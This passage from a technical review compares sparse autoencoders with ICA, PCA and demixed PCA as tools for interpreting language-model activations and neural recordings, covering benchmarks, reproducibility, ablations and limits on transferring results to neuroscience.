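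However, when Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 25 to 40. A complete set of principal or independent components would have left perplexity at 25 because it reconstructs the activations exactly, but nearly all of those components would be active on every token.

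### A better-fitted ICA

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) argues that researchers have underestimated ICA because they fitted it badly. The 2023 comparison used a standard FastICA program, which often fails to converge on language-model data, partly because a few tokens have very large activations. If one token in 1,000 has an activation vector 100 times as long as the others', such tokens contribute 91% of the total sum of squares. Whitening and the search for non-Gaussian directions then depend mostly on those tokens.

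Liu and Han made three changes:

- They divide each token's activation vector by its length, so that no token dominates.
- FastICA normally counts as converged only when every component has stopped changing. If this fails, they accept a fit in which 95% of components have stopped, and flag the others as unstable.
- If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers they could accept with one million tokens per layer, before they reduced the number of components.

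| Rule for accepting a layer | Original activations | Activations scaled to equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Every component has converged | 2 | 8 |
| At least 95% have converged | 6 | 10 |

Rescaling helps, raising the number of layers that pass the strict rule from 2 to 8. The 95% rule mostly changes what counts as success. Liu and Han point out that most directions may have converged even in a layer that the strict rule rejects, so the 2023 components could have been largely sound despite poor convergence. The 2023 comparison also used a different model. Liu and Han's results show that the old ICA baseline was unreliable, but not how much higher a better fit would have scored.

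Liu and Han applied their procedure to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, again with one million tokens per layer. Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2 each took 4 to 16 billion tokens to train.

The researchers sampled 50 converged components from each model, and a human annotator tried to describe what each one responded to. The annotator looked at the component's strongest examples, wrote a label, and tested it on new sentences. One GPT-2 component, for instance, scored −22.7 on "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball" but only +1.5 on "through" in the same position. The annotator labeled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence and found no clear label for 8. A second expert tested the 127 confident labels on further sentences and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

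These are good results for ICA, but they don't show that it beats an SAE, because the annotators did not label SAE features or principal components in the same way. The second expert also saw the first one's labels, which could have made agreement more likely.

Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text a component needs before it responds. The more non-Gaussian components tended to need less, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 across the three models. A component that responds to one word is easier to describe from a few examples than one that depends on a whole paragraph. This may partly explain why Cunningham and colleagues found that features with heavy-tailed activity got slightly higher automatic scores. Both kinds of evaluation may favour local patterns over broad ones.

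**Sparse probing** tests how well a simple classifier can identify a text's topic from a few features. For news articles, the test averages each feature's activity over an article and picks the k features whose averages differ most between one topic, such as world news, and all the others. It then trains the classifier on those k features and tests it on new articles. Liu and Han split each principal and independent component into a positive and a negative half, so that the halves resembled SAE features. ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA across eight datasets and two layers per model. It also did better than Matryoshka SAEs cut down to small dictionaries in one layer of Gemma 2.

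As in Laubach's comparison, the gap between PCA and ICA may reflect only how well their axes concentrate the information, not how much of it they retain. Non-Gaussianity was a better guide to useful axes than variance.

**Targeted intervention** tests whether removing a few features affects one topic without affecting others. Liu and Han trained a classifier for each topic, removed the N features most associated with one of them, and measured how much worse each classifier performed. A good set of features harms the intended classifier much more than the others. ICA did better than the public SAEs when N was small or medium. When N was larger, the SAEs did as well as ICA and sometimes better. Liu and Han did not run PCA on this test, and they caution that its results can depend on the benchmark's settings.

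The size of the budget matters because the same N is a different share of each method's total. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so ICA gives at most 4,608 halves, while the public SAE in the comparison has about 16,000 features. Removing 500 takes away at least 11% of ICA's halves but only 3% of the SAE's features, so ICA has more trouble leaving other topics intact.

When only a few features can be used, the SAE's size becomes a disadvantage. If it has split a topic into dozens of narrow features, the top five cover only part of it, whereas one broad ICA component may cover most of it. An analyst who wants to capture a broad topic with a few components may therefore prefer ICA. That doesn't mean ICA's components are closer to the model's own units of computation, since a broad component could combine several of those units.

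ICA can't return more components than the data has dimensions, so it can't replace an SAE where fine detail matters. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and many others each responded to a single concept in several languages and in images. But about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that were.

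ICA and SAEs find related directions, but few that match closely. Liu and Han matched each ICA component with the SAE feature that had the most similar vector. In their annotated samples, the median cosine similarity of these pairs was 0.42 to 0.44, depending on the model. If GPT-2's SAE features were about 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a component would reach only about 0.16. The highest similarity in each sample was between 0.68 and 0.75, close to the threshold of 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues used to decide whether an SAE feature had reappeared with another random seed.

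Comparing an SAE feature with its nearest ICA component can expose a poor label. One Gemma 2 feature had the public label "positive affirmations and encouragement", while the nearest ICA component seemed to respond to stories about women. The SAE feature's activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's hobbies, 77 on the same sentence about a man, and about 41 on a sentence about a man who likes cars and football. If the feature represented only encouragement, its activation should not have changed with the person's gender.

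### Using PCA to improve an SAE

The very large activations that disrupt ICA also affect SAEs. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these activations can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along the first principal component. This component is similar to a global population mode in a neural recording, although a few extreme tokens cause it.

A dominant first component makes explained variance almost useless as a measure of an SAE's quality. If that component accounts for 99.9% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance still explains 99.97% of the total. Delisle and Tan report a dictionary that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

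The dominant component also makes SAEs less reproducible. Many combinations of sparse features can produce it, and each training run found a different one. The most important features were especially hard to reproduce. Of the 50 whose removal did the most damage, an average of 47 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Delisle and Tan's solution is to remove the first principal component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. With the same number of active features, the new SAEs also harmed the model's predictions up to 44% less. Using PCA and an SAE together can therefore work better than choosing one, because PCA can handle the single dominant direction and leave the many smaller ones to the SAE.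 The same step might help with recordings dominated by arousal, although the global mode may be part of what the experimenter wants to explain.

### Crossed designs and demixed PCA

None of these tests measures whether a feature follows one variable while others change independently, as demixed PCA does. *RAVEL* (2024) comes closer by testing how well interpretability methods, including PCA and SAEs, disentangle what a language model represents about entities. For each type of entity, it trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama 2 7B, using 100,000 sentences from Wikipedia. It notes that neither PCA nor SAEs give features with obvious meanings.

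The study of Cinderella stories applied demixed PCA to a language model's output, but it was not designed to evaluate SAEs. A direct comparison would be easier with text than with animals, because a writer can supply hundreds of examples of every combination of topic, tone and language, including combinations that rarely occur naturally. This would avoid the missing conditions and unequal trial counts that limit demixed PCA in experiments.

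### Sparse autoencoders on neural recordings

Studies applying SAEs to neural recordings have so far mainly tested whether the method gives sensible results at all. *NLDisco: A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery*, by Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina, presents software that fits sparse encoder–decoder networks to neural data. Its abstract reports that the software recovered the known features in a synthetic dataset, but doesn't give the dataset's size or a comparison with PCA, ICA or demixed PCA. Without a comparison, this result is hard to judge, because ICA also recovers sparse, independent sources when there are no more sources than neurons. In real recordings, the analyst matches the features to behavioural or environmental variables after fitting.

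**Mouse visual cortex.** *Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) used much more data, but fitted the SAE to an artificial network instead of to the neurons. The network, POYO+, uses calcium imaging to predict what a mouse sees and does, and was trained on hundreds of sessions from 256 mice. Just before its final predictions, POYO+ condenses the neural activity into 64 signals. The SAE expands these into 192 features, with about 20 active at a time, and passes its reconstruction of the signals to the prediction step.

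The reconstruction explained 88.5% of the variance in the 64 signals. The network's accuracy in identifying the direction of a moving striped pattern fell from about 45% to just above 40% (chance was 12.5%). The SAE therefore kept most of the information the network used.

Freeman and colleagues related the features to the pattern's eight directions and five speeds of flicker. A typical SAE feature responded to 40% of the 40 combinations, compared with 90% for one of the original 64 signals. They took this as evidence that the SAE made the signals more selective. But they measured responses by absolute value, and the original signals can be negative. If a signal is positive for some patterns and negative for others, splitting it into its positive and negative parts could by itself cut the share from 90% to about 45%. Splitting principal components in the same way would have been a better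 baseline. A feature that responds to 16 of 40 patterns is also far from having a single meaning.

To find out which patterns a feature preferred, Freeman and colleagues used the network's high-confidence predictions rather than the patterns the mouse actually saw. A feature can therefore seem tuned to a direction because it makes the network more likely to predict that direction.

The same caution applies to the ablation results. When Freeman and colleagues switched off the features linked to one direction, accuracy fell substantially for that direction and changed little for the others. Some loss of accuracy was almost guaranteed, since these features feed directly into the prediction step. The small effect on other directions is more informative because it shows that the features were fairly specific to their direction.

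A second ablation used cell type, a label the network never received in training. Some mice carried the calcium indicator only in a type of inhibitory neuron called SST, and others only in a type called VIP. Switching off the features associated with SST neurons reduced the accuracy of identifying them from 73% to 56%, but did not affect the accuracy for VIP neurons. Some information about SST neurons remained, which Freeman and colleagues attribute to features that mix the two types.

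The study compared the SAE only with the original 64 signals, not with PCA, ICA or demixed PCA. Yet the experiment suited demixed PCA unusually well, because all 40 combinations of direction and flicker occurred, typically 15 times per session. A direct comparison could have tested whether the SAE separated the two variables better than demixed PCA, which uses their labels.

**Signals without trials.** DUNL (deconvolutional unrolled neural learning) is a relative of the SAE that looks for brief events in time. Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, introduced it for single neurons and other single signals. It describes a signal's average level y as

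y(t) = baseline + Σₖ Σ_τ hₖ(τ) xₖ(t − τ).

Each kernel hₖ is the shape of one kind of response, and xₖ is nonzero only when that response begins. The value of xₖ at that time is the response's strength. For spike counts, the sum then passes through a function that keeps the firing rate positive.

Suppose a neuron's response to an event is 3, 2, 1 over three time bins. If one event happens in the first bin and another, twice as strong, in the second, the responses add up to 3, 8, 5, 2. An average aligned to the first event would show this as a single large response. DUNL can represent it with one kernel (3, 2, 1) and two event strengths (1 and 2). It finds the events with a many-step search, which avoids much of the loss caused by the one-step read-out of an ordinary SAE.

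DUNL's kernels have weights over time instead of over neurons, so they are not components in the sense used for PCA and ICA. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, argues that PCA and nonnegative matrix factorization capture trends across a whole dataset but can't break down a single neuron's activity into local events. This is true of PCA in its usual form, because a data matrix with one row has only one principal component, the signal itself. An analyst could cut the signal into windows and make each window a column, but events at different positions in the windows would then produce the shifted waves that make principal components misleading.

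Costa, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments*, applied DUNL to recordings with no trials or conditions, so demixed PCA would have had nothing to average. Optical fibres recorded the activity of dopamine-carrying nerve fibres in the striatum while a mouse freely explored objects in a box. The researchers expected signals in the lower (ventral) striatum to carry only value, and those in the upper (dorsal) striatum to combine value with other things, such as movement and threat. The most stable model had one kernel for the ventral part and two for the dorsal part.

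This fits their hypothesis but tests it only indirectly, since the hypothesis is about variables and the analysis counts response shapes. If value and threat caused responses of the same shape, one kernel would describe both. If the response to value sometimes lasted longer, describing it might take two kernels. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would need to label what the mouse was doing at each event. Costa and colleagues chose among DUNL models with different numbers of kernels and levels of sparsity, and their abstract doesn't mention a comparison with PCA or ICA.

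In 2026, *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* used DUNL on neurons in the olfactory cortex. It gave DUNL the exact times of the odour pulses and fitted one kernel per neuron. With these times fixed, DUNL estimates the shape and strength of each response, much as a regression would, and separates responses that overlap, but it no longer discovers when events happen.

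Ba acknowledges that people usually have to label the components that DUNL and SAEs extract, and asks whether these are really the true ones.

### Why results from language models may not transfer

Language models provide far more data than neural recordings do. At one token per 50-millisecond time bin, the million tokens that Liu and Han used for each layer would correspond to 14 hours of recording, and the 4 billion tokens behind the smallest training run for Google's Gemma SAEs would correspond to more than six years. The gap is even wider because neighbouring time bins resemble each other. ICA needs less data than sparse autoencoders, and this may matter more in neuroscience than its scores on language models, although those scores don't guarantee that it would find the right components in a short, noisy recording.

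Neural recordings are also noisier than language model activations. Running the same text through the same language model normally gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding errors, whereas neurons fire differently each time an animal sees the same stimulus. This noise is a particular problem for methods that use thresholds. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features, none of them truly active, and each read-out has independent Gaussian noise. A threshold of three standard deviations would let through an average of 1.35 false activations per time bin. It would also miss a real feature with a strength of two standard deviations about 84% of the time. Noise also affects PCA and ICA, but it changes their signals gradually instead of switching features on and off.

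Experimenters also record only a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit, while researchers can read every unit in a layer of a language model. Overlapping features are harder to separate with fewer neurons. Two random directions in a population of 10,000 neurons typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01. If experimenters record only 100 of those neurons, the typical similarity rises to 0.1, so each feature interferes ten times as much with the others. An SAE can't recover distinctions that depend on unrecorded neurons, no matter how many features the analyst asks for.

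Finally, researchers can remove a feature from a language model, run the identical text again and attribute any change to the removal. No animal repeats a trial exactly, and stimulating a chosen pattern of neurons is much less precise than editing a model's activations. The ablations in POYO+ were precise because they changed the artificial network. They showed which features the network needed to predict what the mouse saw, but the mouse's cortex may not use those features.
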